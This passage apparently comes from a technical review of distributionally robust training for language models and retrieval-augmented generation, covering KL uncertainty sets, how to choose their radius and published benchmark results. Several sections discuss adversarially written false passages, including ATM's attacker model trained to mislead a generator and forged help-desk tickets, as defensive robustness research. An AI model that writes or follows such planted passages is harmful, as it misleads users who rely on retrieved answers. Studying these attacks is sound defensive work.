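*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* puts a KL ball around the distribution of these pairs. Its algorithm, KLDPO, applies the usual KL weights to the pairs but fixes the temperature rather than the radius. The temperatures for the larger models were very low. At a temperature of λ = 0.01, a pair with a loss 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight.

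In the cleanest test, the researchers trained GPT-2 on preferences generated from a reward that gave a weight of 0.1 to anger and 0.9 to fear, then moved the test preferences towards anger. DPO did well near the training mix but got much worse as the preferences moved away, while KLDPO stayed stable. The researchers drew the labels at random from a preference model, so the angrier response won in some training pairs. A KL ball can cover this shift because an adversary could give those pairs more weight.

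A larger test is harder to interpret. The researchers tuned Llama models on general-purpose prompts, using a reward model to choose the best and worst of ten responses, and tested them on standard benchmarks. With the 8-billion-parameter model and λ = 0.01, KLDPO scored higher than DPO on following instructions (0.75 vs. 0.62) and competition maths (0.22 vs. 0.03), but lower on MUSR, a test of multistep reasoning (0.36 vs. 0.44).

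A maths score of 0.03 is so low that DPO may have damaged the model, in which case some of KLDPO's gain would come from avoiding that damage. Overtraining alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. On the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 0.48 on following instructions after two, four and six passes through the data, while KLDPO scored up to 0.56.

Sahu and Wells apply the same weights to a method that trains on the model's own responses. In each round, the current model π_t writes responses to a prompt, and a reward model r scores them. The loss for two responses is

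ℓ = ( (1/η) [log π(a₁|x)/π_t(a₁|x) − log π(a₂|x)/π_t(a₂|x)] − [r(x,a₁) − r(x,a₂)] )²

Training thus makes the change in the responses' relative log-probability match the difference in their rewards, with η setting the scale. This uses how much better one response is, whereas DPO uses only which one is better.

They trained Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness from another dataset. The score was the share of test pairs for which tuning had raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one:

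| Method | 1-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO with KL weights | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Regression without DRO | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Regression with KL weights | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Regression with chi-square | 77.3% | 78.0% |

KL weights raised each method's score by about 2 to 2.5 points, but the reported error margins overlap slightly. The test also used recorded responses, so it doesn't show whether the models' own responses improved.

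Robust preference tuning may need more data too. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the error in KLDPO's parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the error bound would therefore take 16 times as much data instead of four times. Sahu and Wells argue that the proof has a gap, because it applies bounds for fixed parameters to parameters that depend on the data. They prove the n^(−1/2) rate for their own method. Both analyses assume a simplified model and good data coverage throughout the uncertainty set, so we can't tell from either how many examples a real generator needs.

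### Reweighting parts of an answer

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* puts the KL ball around parts of the model's own answers. It splits each answer into up to eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting where the model gave the next token a probability below 5%. A new reasoning step often begins at these points.

The paper reports gains of 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench over the same training without DRO, but these come from different versions of the method. The chi-square version produced the maths gain and the KL version the coding gain. The researchers used Llama 3 for maths and Qwen3 for code, both with 8 billion parameters:

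| Test | Without DRO | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| School maths in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| Short coding tasks (HumanEval) | 87.8 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| Competitive coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |

The KL version solved four more of the 500 problems in MATH-500. It only matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on LiveCodeBench, and it lost 2.4 points on HumanEval. Each result comes from a single training run, so we can't tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

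The comparison between the two divergences is uneven because the KL radius was 0.01 and the chi-square radius was 0.1. For small shifts, the chi-square divergence as the paper defines it is about twice the KL divergence. The chi-square adversary's radius was therefore equivalent to a KL radius of about 0.05, five times the one the KL adversary had.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from robustness. Both versions gained more on GSM8K, the test closest to the training data, than on its Spanish translation. When the researchers trained on GSM8K itself in a separate experiment, the KL version scored 80.1, compared with 80.2 without DRO. This suggests that the weights help only when training and test data differ. But when the researchers added the same weights to a standard method with less detailed rewards, its MATH-500 score fell from 17.0 to 15.8 with KL and 14.2 with chi-square.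 The benefit seems to depend on rewards that identify which part of an answer went wrong.

### What would have to hold for RAG

To apply any of these methods to RAG, a developer would put the retrieved passages in the prompt. The KL ball would then cover changes in passage quality, provided the training data already contained both good and bad lists of passages.

The feedback would also have to distinguish answers that use the passages well from answers that merely sound good. For example, a preference pair could contrast an answer that gives the steps in the manual with one that gives the instructions in the false ticket. A general reward model may not rank these correctly, since both answers can be clear and polite, and the model has no information about which procedure the company uses.

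Finally, the radius would have to be large enough to cover plausible shifts in retrieval. At the KL radius of 0.01 used in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, an adversary could raise the weight on answers to false passages from 5% to only about 8%. If a spam attack raised the actual share to 20%, the new distribution would be outside the ball.

### Three uses of KL divergence

A paper about "KL-regularised" training of a generator may not involve DRO at all, because KL divergence has at least two other common uses. The three expressions are

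- a ball around the data: KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ
- a reference penalty: β KL(π(·|x)‖π_ref(·|x))
- a consistency penalty: α KL(p(·|x,D)‖p(·|x,D′))

In the last expression, D is the normal list of passages and D′ the altered one.

| Use | What KL compares | What happens when the developer increases the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ball around the data | Two distributions of training examples | A larger ρ lets the adversary choose a more different mix |
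| Reference penalty | Two models given the same prompt | A larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one |
| Consistency penalty | One model given two passage lists | A larger α makes the answers depend less on which list the model receives |

Only the KL ball specifies a set of distributions for the worst case. A reference penalty, which keeps the new model close to the starting model, can even reduce robustness. If the starting model tends to repeat whatever a ticket says, the penalty preserves some of that tendency.

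One reason for the confusion is that the ball and the reference penalty lead to almost the same formula. Maximising a reward r under a reference penalty gives response probabilities proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β), so responses with a high reward become more likely. The worst-case distribution is proportional to P × exp(ℓ/λ), which gives more weight to examples with a high loss. KLDPO uses both, with β inside the loss on each pair and λ in the weights across pairs.

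*ATM* (2024) has a consistency penalty for its generator and a reference penalty for a second model, the attacker, which writes false passages. The attacker's objective is to maximise

E_{d′∼A}[perplexity of the correct answer given d′] − β KL(A‖A_ref)

where A is the attacker's distribution over false passages and A_ref is that of its starting version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high when the generator finds the correct answer unlikely.

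This objective has the same form as the KL adversary's problem, with perplexity as the loss and β as the temperature. Here the reference penalty applies to the adversary itself, so the objective resembles a worst case over false passages, centred on the untrained attacker. But the researchers only approximate the objective, by training on pairs of the most and least damaging passages. They also set no radius, so the method gives no bound on the generator's risk.

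### Robust tuning without an uncertainty set

*ATM* is also a useful test of how a generator learns from bad passages, although its Llama 2 generator is now old. In each training round, the attacker first learned to write more misleading passages. The researchers added these to the retrieved passages and shuffled the list. The generator then learned to answer correctly from the altered list, subject to the consistency penalty.

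In the main test, each question came with five retrieved passages and five false ones from a language model not used in training. After two rounds, exact-match accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 46.3% to 54.2%. The gains were smaller on TriviaQA (57.8% to 59.8%) and WebQuestions (44.9% to 47.3%). On PopQA, which the researchers didn't use in training, accuracy rose from 34.1% to 42.1% after one round but was only 40.2% after three.

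The advantage was smaller when the false passages came from a different source, Llama 3 70B. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 41.4% to 46.3% over three rounds, but RetRobust, a larger generator trained to withstand irrelevant passages, scored 49.1%.

The researchers also varied the size of the consistency penalty. After three rounds, the exact-match accuracies were:

| α | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
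|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 46.3% | 57.8% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 48.1% | 55.3% | 45.5% |
| 0.1 | 53.0% | 59.6% | 43.6% |
| 0.2 | 53.7% | 58.2% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 57.1% | 43.8% |

Training on false passages without the penalty (α = 0) helped little and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA. A moderate penalty produced most of the gain on Natural Questions, but α = 0.5 made the generator perform worse on all three datasets than it had before adversarial training.

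It is less certain whether this training hurts performance when retrieval is clean. The researchers varied the number of false passages from zero to nine out of ten and describe the generator as comparable to the strongest competing models when few passages were false. That comparison does not rule out some loss relative to the same generator trained only on clean passages.

*Rethinking the Reranker* trains its generator on evidence at the limit of what it can handle, whereas a worst-case adversary would choose passages from which the generator can't answer at all. Leaving out those passages may make training more useful, but good results on borderline evidence then give little indication of how the generator would perform on them.

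Liu and colleagues' *Beyond Semantic Relevance* trains a reranker on queries with false beliefs, which could help it keep a misleading page out of the prompt. The training changes only the reranker, so the generator is no better at handling a misleading page that gets through.

### When the generator ignores good passages

Training on bad passages can teach a generator to stop using passages altogether. Suppose the developer in the earlier example had used the correct VPN steps as the target in all four cases. Compare the generator in that example with one that ignores the passages and answers from memory, with a loss of 1.0 in every case:

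| | Average loss | Worst-case risk at ρ = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the passages | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Answers from memory | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training selects the generator that uses the retrieved passages. Once the radius exceeds about 0.25, worst-case training selects the one that ignores them, even though its loss is five times as high when the passages are relevant. The generator that ignores passages would also keep giving the old steps after a procedure changes.

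A consistency penalty creates a similar incentive, because a generator that ignores passages gives the same output for both lists and so has zero penalty. *ATM* partly counters this by leaving the retrieved passages in the altered list, where the generator can still find the answer. But its initial training includes questions without passages, which rewards memorisation. The paper attributes the fall in accuracy at α = 0.5 to unstable training, but the generator may instead have stopped using the passages, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

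Better training targets remove much of the incentive. If the correct response to the Wi-Fi page is "These pages don't cover VPN passwords", the generator has to read the page to know when to give that answer. The developer should also check that the generator doesn't start giving it when the manual page is retrieved.

Standard accuracy tests can miss the problem because the generator may be able to answer popular trivia questions without the passages. A more direct test is to edit a relevant page so that it gives a different but plausible answer, such as resetting the password at the front desk, and count how often the generator gives the edited answer. If that rate drops sharply after robust training, the generator is relying more on memory. Lewis and colleagues' test with two Wikipedia indexes uses the same principle, because a generator that ignored the passages would give the same answers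 with both.

Another check is to compare the generator's accuracy with relevant passages and with none, on questions about facts newer than its training data. A generator that uses the passages should do much better with them. The developer can also measure the KL divergence between the generator's output distributions before and after the passages change. The divergence should be small when an irrelevant passage is added and large when the answer in the relevant passage is changed. If it is small in both cases, the generator is probably ignoring the passages.

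A generator that repeats whatever a page says would follow every edit and pass that test perfectly, so the developer also needs a test with false passages. The two tests can conflict. A page that says "reset your password at the front desk" might be a forgery or next month's policy. These cases need different answers, but they look identical if the prompt contains only the text, and no weighting of the training examples can resolve that. The generator needs more information, such as the page's date, its author or whether it comes from the official manual.

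## Choosing the radius and paying for it in nominal accuracy

Whichever part of the system a developer trains, a KL ball needs a radius, and its size can decide which model worst-case training selects.

### How the radius selects a model

Suppose 2% of the help desk's training queries concern visas. Model A has a loss of 0.2 on common queries and 2.0 on visa queries, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 1.0. Model A has the lower average loss on the training mix, 0.236 against 0.314, so ERM selects A.

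If the visa share rises to s, the expected loss is 0.2 + 1.8s for A and 0.3 + 0.7s for B. The two are equal at s = 1/11, or about 9%. A shift from 2% to 9% has a KL divergence of about 0.07, so worst-case training selects A below that radius and B above it:

| Radius ρ | Highest visa share in the ball | Worst-case risk of A | Worst-case risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.236 | 0.314 |
| 0.01 | 4.3% | 0.277 | 0.330 |
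| 0.07 | 9.1% | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3.91 | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

B's loss on the nominal mix is a third higher, whether or not the surge in visa queries comes. If the visa share switches between 2% and 20%, B has the lower average loss only if the desk handles more than about 39% of its queries at the higher share. The possibility of a 20% share is therefore not enough to justify a radius of 0.30. One better justification is that a wrong visa answer does more harm than a wrong password answer, but giving visa errors a higher loss would address that more directly.

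### An approximation for small radii

When ρ is small, the worst-case risk is roughly

E_P[ℓ] + √(2ρ Var_P(ℓ))

In the dual, when the temperature λ is high, λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is approximately the mean loss plus Var_P(ℓ)/(2λ). Adding λρ and minimising over λ gives the mean loss plus √(2ρ Var_P(ℓ)). So for a small radius ρ, worst-case training is close to ordinary training with a penalty on how much the loss varies between queries.

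The standard deviation of the loss is 0.252 for A and 0.098 for B. At ρ = 0.01, the approximation gives 0.272 for A and 0.328 for B, close to the exact values in the table. At ρ = 0.07, it gives 0.330 and 0.351, but the exact value is 0.364 for both. It therefore puts the switch from A to B at a radius of about 0.13, nearly twice the correct value. At ρ = 0.30, it gives A a risk of 0.43 instead of 0.56.

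The error comes from skewness. The next term in the expansion is ρκ₃/(3 Var_P(ℓ)), where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of the loss from its mean. A small group with a high loss makes this term large. For model A, it stays below a tenth of the square-root term only while ρ is under about 0.004. So the approximation is least reliable for rare, difficult queries, which are the usual reason for using DRO, and it underestimates the risk there.

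Zhou and Liu give the same expression as an upper bound for a chi-square ball. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* adds that this bound is exact as long as no example would need a negative weight. In the visa example, that condition holds until visas have all the weight. So 0.43 is A's exact worst case under a chi-square ball with Zhou and Liu's scaling, but a KL ball with the same numerical radius allows a worse result.

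### A radius from sampling error

The best-developed theory for choosing ρ concerns sampling error. Even if the data distribution never changes, a finite training sample differs a little from it. Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024), in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, use the standard result that, for K possible outcomes, 2n times the KL divergence of the true distribution from the sample tends to a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom as the sample size n grows.

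The 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the radius is 3.84/(2n). For 10,000 training queries, the radius is about 0.0002, which lets the share of visa queries rise from 2% to at most 2.3%.

One degree of freedom is enough even for a help desk with dozens of kinds of query, because the aim is to bound one number, the expected loss, and the ball doesn't have to contain the whole true distribution to do that. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2016) derives this reduction to one degree of freedom. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) shows that for the mean of a single quantity, such as the loss of a fixed model, the resulting interval has the intended coverage in large samples. (Its KL divergence runs in the reverse direction, but the two directions nearly agree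 at radii this small.) *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a similar relaxation, in which the ball needs to contain only one distribution whose learned parameters are compatible with the true distribution.

Even the stricter requirement, that the ball contain the full mix of 50 kinds of query with 95% confidence, would need a radius ρ of only about 0.003.

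None of these rules is designed for a change in the distribution. According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, data-driven radii are usually inversely proportional to the number of data points. A company that recorded ten times as many queries would therefore use a radius one tenth as large, even though a change in visa rules would be just as likely. The formula gives a radius of 0.07, the value needed to select model B, only when the sample has about 27 queries.

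Bootstrap methods have the same limitation if they resample individual queries. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* draws resamples, measures how far each one lies from the reference distribution, and sets the radius to the distance at a chosen confidence level. A help desk could resample whole weeks of queries instead, so that the radius also reflects how demand varies from week to week.

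*Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) warns that reading the radius as a confidence level may be meaningless if the nominal distribution is wrong. The nominal distribution is almost certainly wrong for a developer who trains on last year's tickets to answer this year's questions. The paper proposes matching each radius to a problem without DRO that has the same optimal value and limits the probability of a bad outcome. The developer can then see how cautious a radius is, but still has to decide how much caution is appropriate.

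### A radius from past changes

A more direct approach is to measure how much the query mix has changed in the past. The developer sorts old queries into categories, computes the KL divergence of each month's mix from the training mix, and sets ρ near the top of the range of these divergences.

A month with 4% visa queries has a divergence of 0.008, and one with 12% has a divergence of 0.12. If only one of the 24 months in the logs reached 12%, the developer must decide whether to plan for that month, and more data from ordinary months won't settle this. A developer who plans for it will select model B, while one who dismisses it as a fluke will select model A.

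*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) automates a similar idea, though it uses neither KL divergence nor text. It trains the radius to approximate a high quantile of forecast errors under current conditions, with a separate penalty to keep the set from becoming too large. A help desk could likewise use a larger radius before a product launch than in a quiet month.

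Small samples can make an unchanged mix of queries look as if it had shifted. With 200 queries a month across 50 categories, the measured divergence would average about 49/400, or 0.12, even if the underlying mix stayed the same. Merging categories reduces this noise but can hide real changes. For example, a surge in visa queries might go undetected within a broad "human resources" category that stayed at 10% of all queries.

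The adversary should also reweight the same categories that the developer used to measure the radius. If it can reweight individual tickets instead, a radius of 0.07 lets it multiply the weight of a single ticket out of 10,000 by about 170. It could then use the whole radius on one mislabelled ticket, although the developer had intended the radius to cover a change in the query mix.

### Why KL is hard to estimate on text

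The developer can't get a useful estimate of the divergence by comparing the query texts directly instead of their categories, because nearly every query is worded differently. If this month's queries include even one that last year's sample lacks, the KL divergence from that sample is infinite, even if the two underlying distributions are close.

Laplace smoothing avoids the infinity by adding a small count to every possible outcome. Yan and colleagues use it in one of their guarantees and note that it introduces bias. With text, this bias can determine the estimated divergence. Suppose there are 10,000 old queries and 500 new ones, all different, and the developer adds one to the old count of every possible query. The estimated divergence is 7.6 nats if the developer assumes that a million queries are possible, and 14.5 nats if the developer assumes a billion.

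Another method is to train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If c(x) is the estimated probability that query x is new, Bayes' rule gives c(x)/(1 − c(x)) as an estimate of Q(x)/P(x). The average of log[c(x)/(1 − c(x))] over held-out new queries estimates KL(Q‖P).

When the visa share rises from 2% to 20%, the best classifier that knows only whether a query concerns visas gives a visa query a 91% chance of being new and any other query a 45% chance. These probabilities yield the correct KL divergence estimate of 0.30, although the classifier is right only 59% of the time. A classifier only slightly better than guessing can therefore indicate a shift large enough to change which model is better.

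The method fails when the supports differ. If new queries mention a product that didn't exist last year, a perfect classifier would assign them a probability of one of being new, and the estimate would be infinite. A real classifier might assign 0.9999, and each such query would then add 9.2 to the sum being averaged. The result would depend mostly on how the developer trained the classifier. A new greeting at the top of every ticket could have the same effect, even if the system still answered just as well.

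The classifier is probably more useful for detecting a shift than for setting ρ. It also requires queries from after the shift, and a developer who has those can add some to the training data.

### A radius from held-out domains

A developer can avoid estimating the KL divergence by testing several radii on a domain left out of training. For example, the developer could train the system at radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, leaving out one department's queries, and keep the radius that gives the lowest loss on those queries. This choice becomes less reliable the less the future shift resembles the shift to the held-out department.

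Ordinary validation data are unsuitable for choosing the radius, because tuning on them favours a radius of zero whenever robustness lowers nominal accuracy. In a portfolio selection example with a KL penalty from *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), every level of robustness gave a lower expected utility on new data than ordinary optimisation did. Likewise, model A would beat B on nearly any large validation sample with 2% visa queries.

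*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) instead chooses the radius by how often the worst-case value covers the actual loss on validation batches. It solves the robust problem again for each candidate radius and, if none reaches the target rate, keeps doubling the largest until one does. The experiment used a purchasing decision and Wasserstein sets, but the procedure could work for a KL ball with months or departments as batches.

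This criterion tests whether the bound holds, not whether the model performs well. A model with a very high worst-case risk would pass easily, so the developer should prefer the smallest radius that meets the target. If all the batches come from the nominal distribution, the procedure again measures only sampling error.

### What published sweeps report

A useful sweep would train the same system at several radii and report scores on nominal and shifted data for each. A limited search found no such study for RAG. Liu and colleagues varied the temperature used to distill document scores into their reranker, but they define no KL ball, so this temperature does not set a radius. They settled on 1.0 because 3.0 blurred the difference between robust and fragile documents.

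The closest language-model results are for KLDPO, which applies KL weights to preference pairs. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests two temperatures on each of two Llama models:

| Model | λ | Instruction following | Competition maths | Multistep reasoning | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | DPO, no reweighting | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
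| | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 8 billion parameters | DPO, no reweighting | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| | 0.005 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Multistep reasoning got worse at each lower temperature in both models, and the larger model's average fell slightly when the temperature dropped from 0.01 to 0.005. These declines may be a sign of too much reweighting. However, all six tests differ from the training task, and the table has no score for the preferences the models trained on, so we can't tell how much robust training reduced performance on the nominal distribution.

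*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* includes a nominal test, but at only one KL radius, 0.01. On that test, the KL version lost almost nothing and the chi-square version lost 0.4 points. The KL version also took 17% longer to train in the maths experiments. But a radius of 0.01 allows little shift, so we can't infer from these results how much a radius of 0.30 would reduce nominal accuracy.

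We have to look outside language models for nominal and shifted scores side by side. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) varied the training radius in a simulated coordination task. The average nominal return was 0.366 without robustness and about 0.33 to 0.35 at the positive radii. Robust training consistently improved returns under a large shift, with smaller gains beyond a moderate radius. Each setting had only three training runs, and the nominal return at a radius of 0.1 was 0.349 ± 0.236, a spread far wider than the drop from 0.366.

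*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) found the same trade-off when reconstructing signals from noisy measurements. A small Wasserstein radius worked better at low noise, and a large one at high noise. Both studies support the general pattern, but neither gives a number that a RAG developer could use.

### Choosing an acceptable loss instead

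Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a limit on nominal loss. The developer chooses a value T, somewhat above the lowest average loss that ordinary training can reach, and solves

minimise λ over θ and λ, subject to E_Q[ℓ] ≤ T + λ KL(Q‖P) for every Q

The constraint applies to every reweighting of the training data, however far from P, but still not to queries that the data lack. Setting Q = P shows that the nominal loss can't exceed T. As the mix moves away from P, the permitted loss rises by λ for each nat of divergence, so a lower λ means a less fragile model. Yan and colleagues show that the constraint is equivalent to

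λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] ≤ T

This is the expression from the KL dual, where λ is the temperature. The developer fixes T, whereas λ comes from the optimisation.

In the visa example, model A has the lowest nominal loss, 0.236. A tolerance of 10% gives T = 0.26, which rules out B because its nominal loss is 0.314. A tolerance of 50% gives T = 0.354, which both models can meet. A then requires λ = 0.69 and B only 0.29, so the method selects B. It switches from A to B at a tolerance of about 36%, slightly more than the 33% by which B's nominal loss exceeds A's.

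The method still implies a radius. At T = 0.354, the worst-case weights for B raise the visa share to about 19%, a divergence of 0.27 nats. But a manager can discuss "up to 10% more loss on ordinary queries" more easily than "0.27 nats". The manager should also ask how the extra loss affects accuracy, because a 10% rise in −log p(y|x) could change many answers or none.

Yan and colleagues tested tolerances of 10% and 50% on a classification task with HIV-1 data, using test sets at increasing KL divergence from the training set. The 10% version did better than ERM at every distance but still got much worse as the shift grew. The 50% version showed no noticeable decline, but it performed worse on the training distribution.

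They also trained image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 in which some classes were rare, then tested them on equal numbers of each class. The size of each shift in nats follows from how they thinned the data:

| Largest to smallest class in training | Shift to equal classes | ERM: average / worst class | Robust satisficing: average / worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.26 nats | 74.9% / 65.8% | 76.3% / 66.4% |
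| 100 to 1 | 0.91 nats | 52.0% / 14.7% | 61.8% / 50.3% |

The benefit was small for the milder shift and very large for the stronger one. The results don't include accuracy on the unequal training mix, so they don't show how much nominal accuracy was lost. The benefit also had limits, since every method had zero accuracy on its worst class on CIFAR-100 with a ratio of 100 to 1.

Training takes more computation than with a fixed temperature, because the algorithm has to search for λ. For each trial value, it minimises the average of exp((ℓ − T)/λ) and checks whether the result is at most one, then repeats this with a higher or lower λ. The minibatch gradients are unbiased because there is no logarithm outside the average. But narrowing λ from a range of 0 to 4 to an interval of 0.1 takes about six training runs, which is a lot of computation for a large generator. Yan and colleagues also describe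 a version with one λ for groups and another for examples within groups, similar in form to separate radii for queries and passages.

### What C-RAG guarantees as the shift grows

The methods so far choose how to train a model. *C-RAG*, by Kang and colleagues, instead bounds the average risk of a finished RAG system within a given Hellinger distance of the calibration data. The formula for this distance, H, is

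H² = 1 − Σ √(P × Q)

The sum runs over all outcomes, so H is zero for identical distributions and one for distributions with no outcome in common. Let R be the average risk on the calibration examples, s the standard deviation of that risk, and r the largest Hellinger distance allowed. Without the allowance for sampling error, the bound is

R + r²(2 − r²)(1 − R) + 2r(1 − r²)√(2 − r²) s

For a system with R = 0.30 and s = 0.20, the bound is 0.37 at r = 0.1, 0.46 at r = 0.2 and 0.57 at r = 0.3. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, sampling error adds more than 0.1 to each of these figures. The bound rises more slowly with r when a system's risk is less variable. For small shifts, the last term is about 2√2 r s, which is the √(2ρ) s term of the variance approximation written in terms of Hellinger distance.

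This result rests on fairly mild assumptions: the risk lies between 0 and 1, the calibration examples are a fair sample from their distribution, and the real shift stays within r. The theorem also caps r at a value that depends on the calibration results. It makes no assumption about the language model's architecture, and it covers queries absent from the calibration data because Hellinger distance stays finite when the supports differ. However, the operator must choose r, which is as hard as choosing a KL radius.

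The theorem treats the RAG system as fixed, including its document collection. If the IT department rewrites the manual, the old calibration results no longer describe the system, and the operator has to calibrate again. The guarantee therefore covers changes in queries and reference answers, but not in the documents.

A second theorem goes further and states that, even under shift, retrieval gives a smaller bound than the same language model would have without it. This theorem holds only with high probability and needs much stronger assumptions. It models the generator as a one-layer transformer and each retrieved example as a single token, and it requires a retriever that does better than chance and a sufficiently large knowledge base. The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, so the proof doesn't cover them, though their results can be consistent with the theorem.

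Kang and colleagues tested the shift bound on four text-generation datasets, with 15 retrieved examples per query and one minus ROUGE-L as the risk. The bound held, rose roughly linearly with distance and remained informative up to r = 0.2. They created the shifts by reweighting existing examples, so the tests didn't include new kinds of query, although the theorem allows them.

In the visa example, a Hellinger radius of r = 0.2 allows the share to rise from 2% to about 17%. The 20% share is slightly outside, at a distance of 0.23, and so is a mix in which a tenth of the queries concern an entirely new product. Every distribution within a KL divergence of ρ also lies within a Hellinger distance of √(1 − e^(−ρ/2)), so a bound at r = 0.2 covers a KL ball of radius 0.08, which is just large enough to include the point where model B overtakes model A.

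The inequalities behind the theorem limit the average risk across test answers, but its wording appears to limit the risk of each answer, which could lead an operator to expect too much. If 30% of answers are completely wrong and the rest are perfect, the average risk is 0.30. A bound of 0.35 would then be correct, even though an employee would have a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer.

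## Testing whether worst-case training helped under real shift

A guarantee like *C-RAG*'s bounds the average risk of a finished system, but it doesn't show whether worst-case training made the system better than ordinary training would have. Showing that requires training the same system both ways and testing both versions after a real change in queries or documents. No such published comparison has turned up for a complete RAG system trained over a KL ball. The nearest evidence comes from tests of off-the-shelf systems, from other kinds of robust training, and from DRO on tasks without retrieval.

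### How existing systems behave when something changes

Published estimates of how fragile RAG systems are range from alarming to reassuring, largely because researchers score different things.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RARE*, built a benchmark of 48,322 questions from 527 company filings, economic surveys and US housing reports. They tested nine generators on about 6,000 of the questions. They altered the queries with typos, synonyms, grammatical changes and irrelevant details, and altered the documents by deleting the answer or translating the text into another language and back. In a separate test, three embedding models retrieved passages from the collection in the normal way.

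The overall robustness scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.57 for Qwen3-14B. Document changes were the weakest point for seven of the nine generators, though Zeng and colleagues describe them as consistently the weakest. The other two, GPT-4.1-mini and the smallest Llama model, did worse on normally retrieved passages.

The scoring rule is debatable because it requires a generator that can answer a question from memory to give that answer whatever the passages contain. A help-desk generator that replied "These pages don't cover VPN passwords" would lose points if it had memorised the procedure, even though its developer may have trained it to reply that way.

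Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more cheerful conclusion. They gave 11 language models 1,500 questions with passages that two ordinary retrievers had found in Wikipedia, and measured how often

- the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without it
- adding passages left the answer no worse than with any smaller number
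- the answer's correctness stayed the same when the order of the passages changed (scored by its standard deviation across orders).

Every model scored above 80% on all three measures. A system that got every question wrong would score 100% on them, because its answers could never get worse, but zero under *RARE*'s rule. The scores above 80% therefore don't contradict the 0.57.

In the Wikipedia study, retrieval also made Mistral Large's answers worse on about 14% of the questions, which the averages don't show. Putting each model's own draft answer into the prompt made all the models more robust by these measures, but seemed to limit the best accuracy they could reach. A generator that relies more on memory is less sensitive to bad passages and benefits less from good ones.

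Neither study changes the document collection. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, did, by expanding a search index of web pages from one part to seven. The generator (DeepSeek V4 Flash), the prompt and the number of passages stayed the same. Since a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt, Ning asked each of 400 questions twice with each index and calculated

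excess change = disagreement between indexes − disagreement within the same index

A second language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same index, so the expansion accounted for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement. When Ning compared the wording instead, the difference was 6.4 points. Exact-match accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

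Accuracy changed little because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. In 800 comparisons, 46 answers changed from matching the reference answer to not matching it, and 34 changed from not matching to matching. In another 155 comparisons, neither answer matched the reference, but the two stated different facts. For example, when a question asked for the top three in the Grand National without specifying a year, the system gave the 2013 result with the small index and the 2019 result with the large one.

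The result is less clear on a set of 200 trivia questions, where the excess was only 2 to 3 points and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. Ning tested only one sequence of expansions, so other pages might have had a different effect. In the main test, the generator was most accurate with no retrieval, so that test is a poor model of a well-tuned help desk.

Much of the change in these tests is synthetic, meaning that the researchers made it:

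| Test | Natural part | Synthetic part |
|---|---|---|
| *RARE*, altered inputs | Source documents | Questions, query edits and document edits |
| *RARE*, normal retrieval | Source documents and retrieval errors | Questions |
| 11 language models | Questions, passages and retrieval errors | Number and order of passages |
| Index expansion | Questions and web pages | Choice of which pages to add, and when |

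Lewis and colleagues' test with Wikipedia indexes from 2016 and 2018 is closer to a natural shift, because real-world changes had altered both the documents and the right answers. None of these tests compares DRO with ERM.

### Robust training and stronger generators

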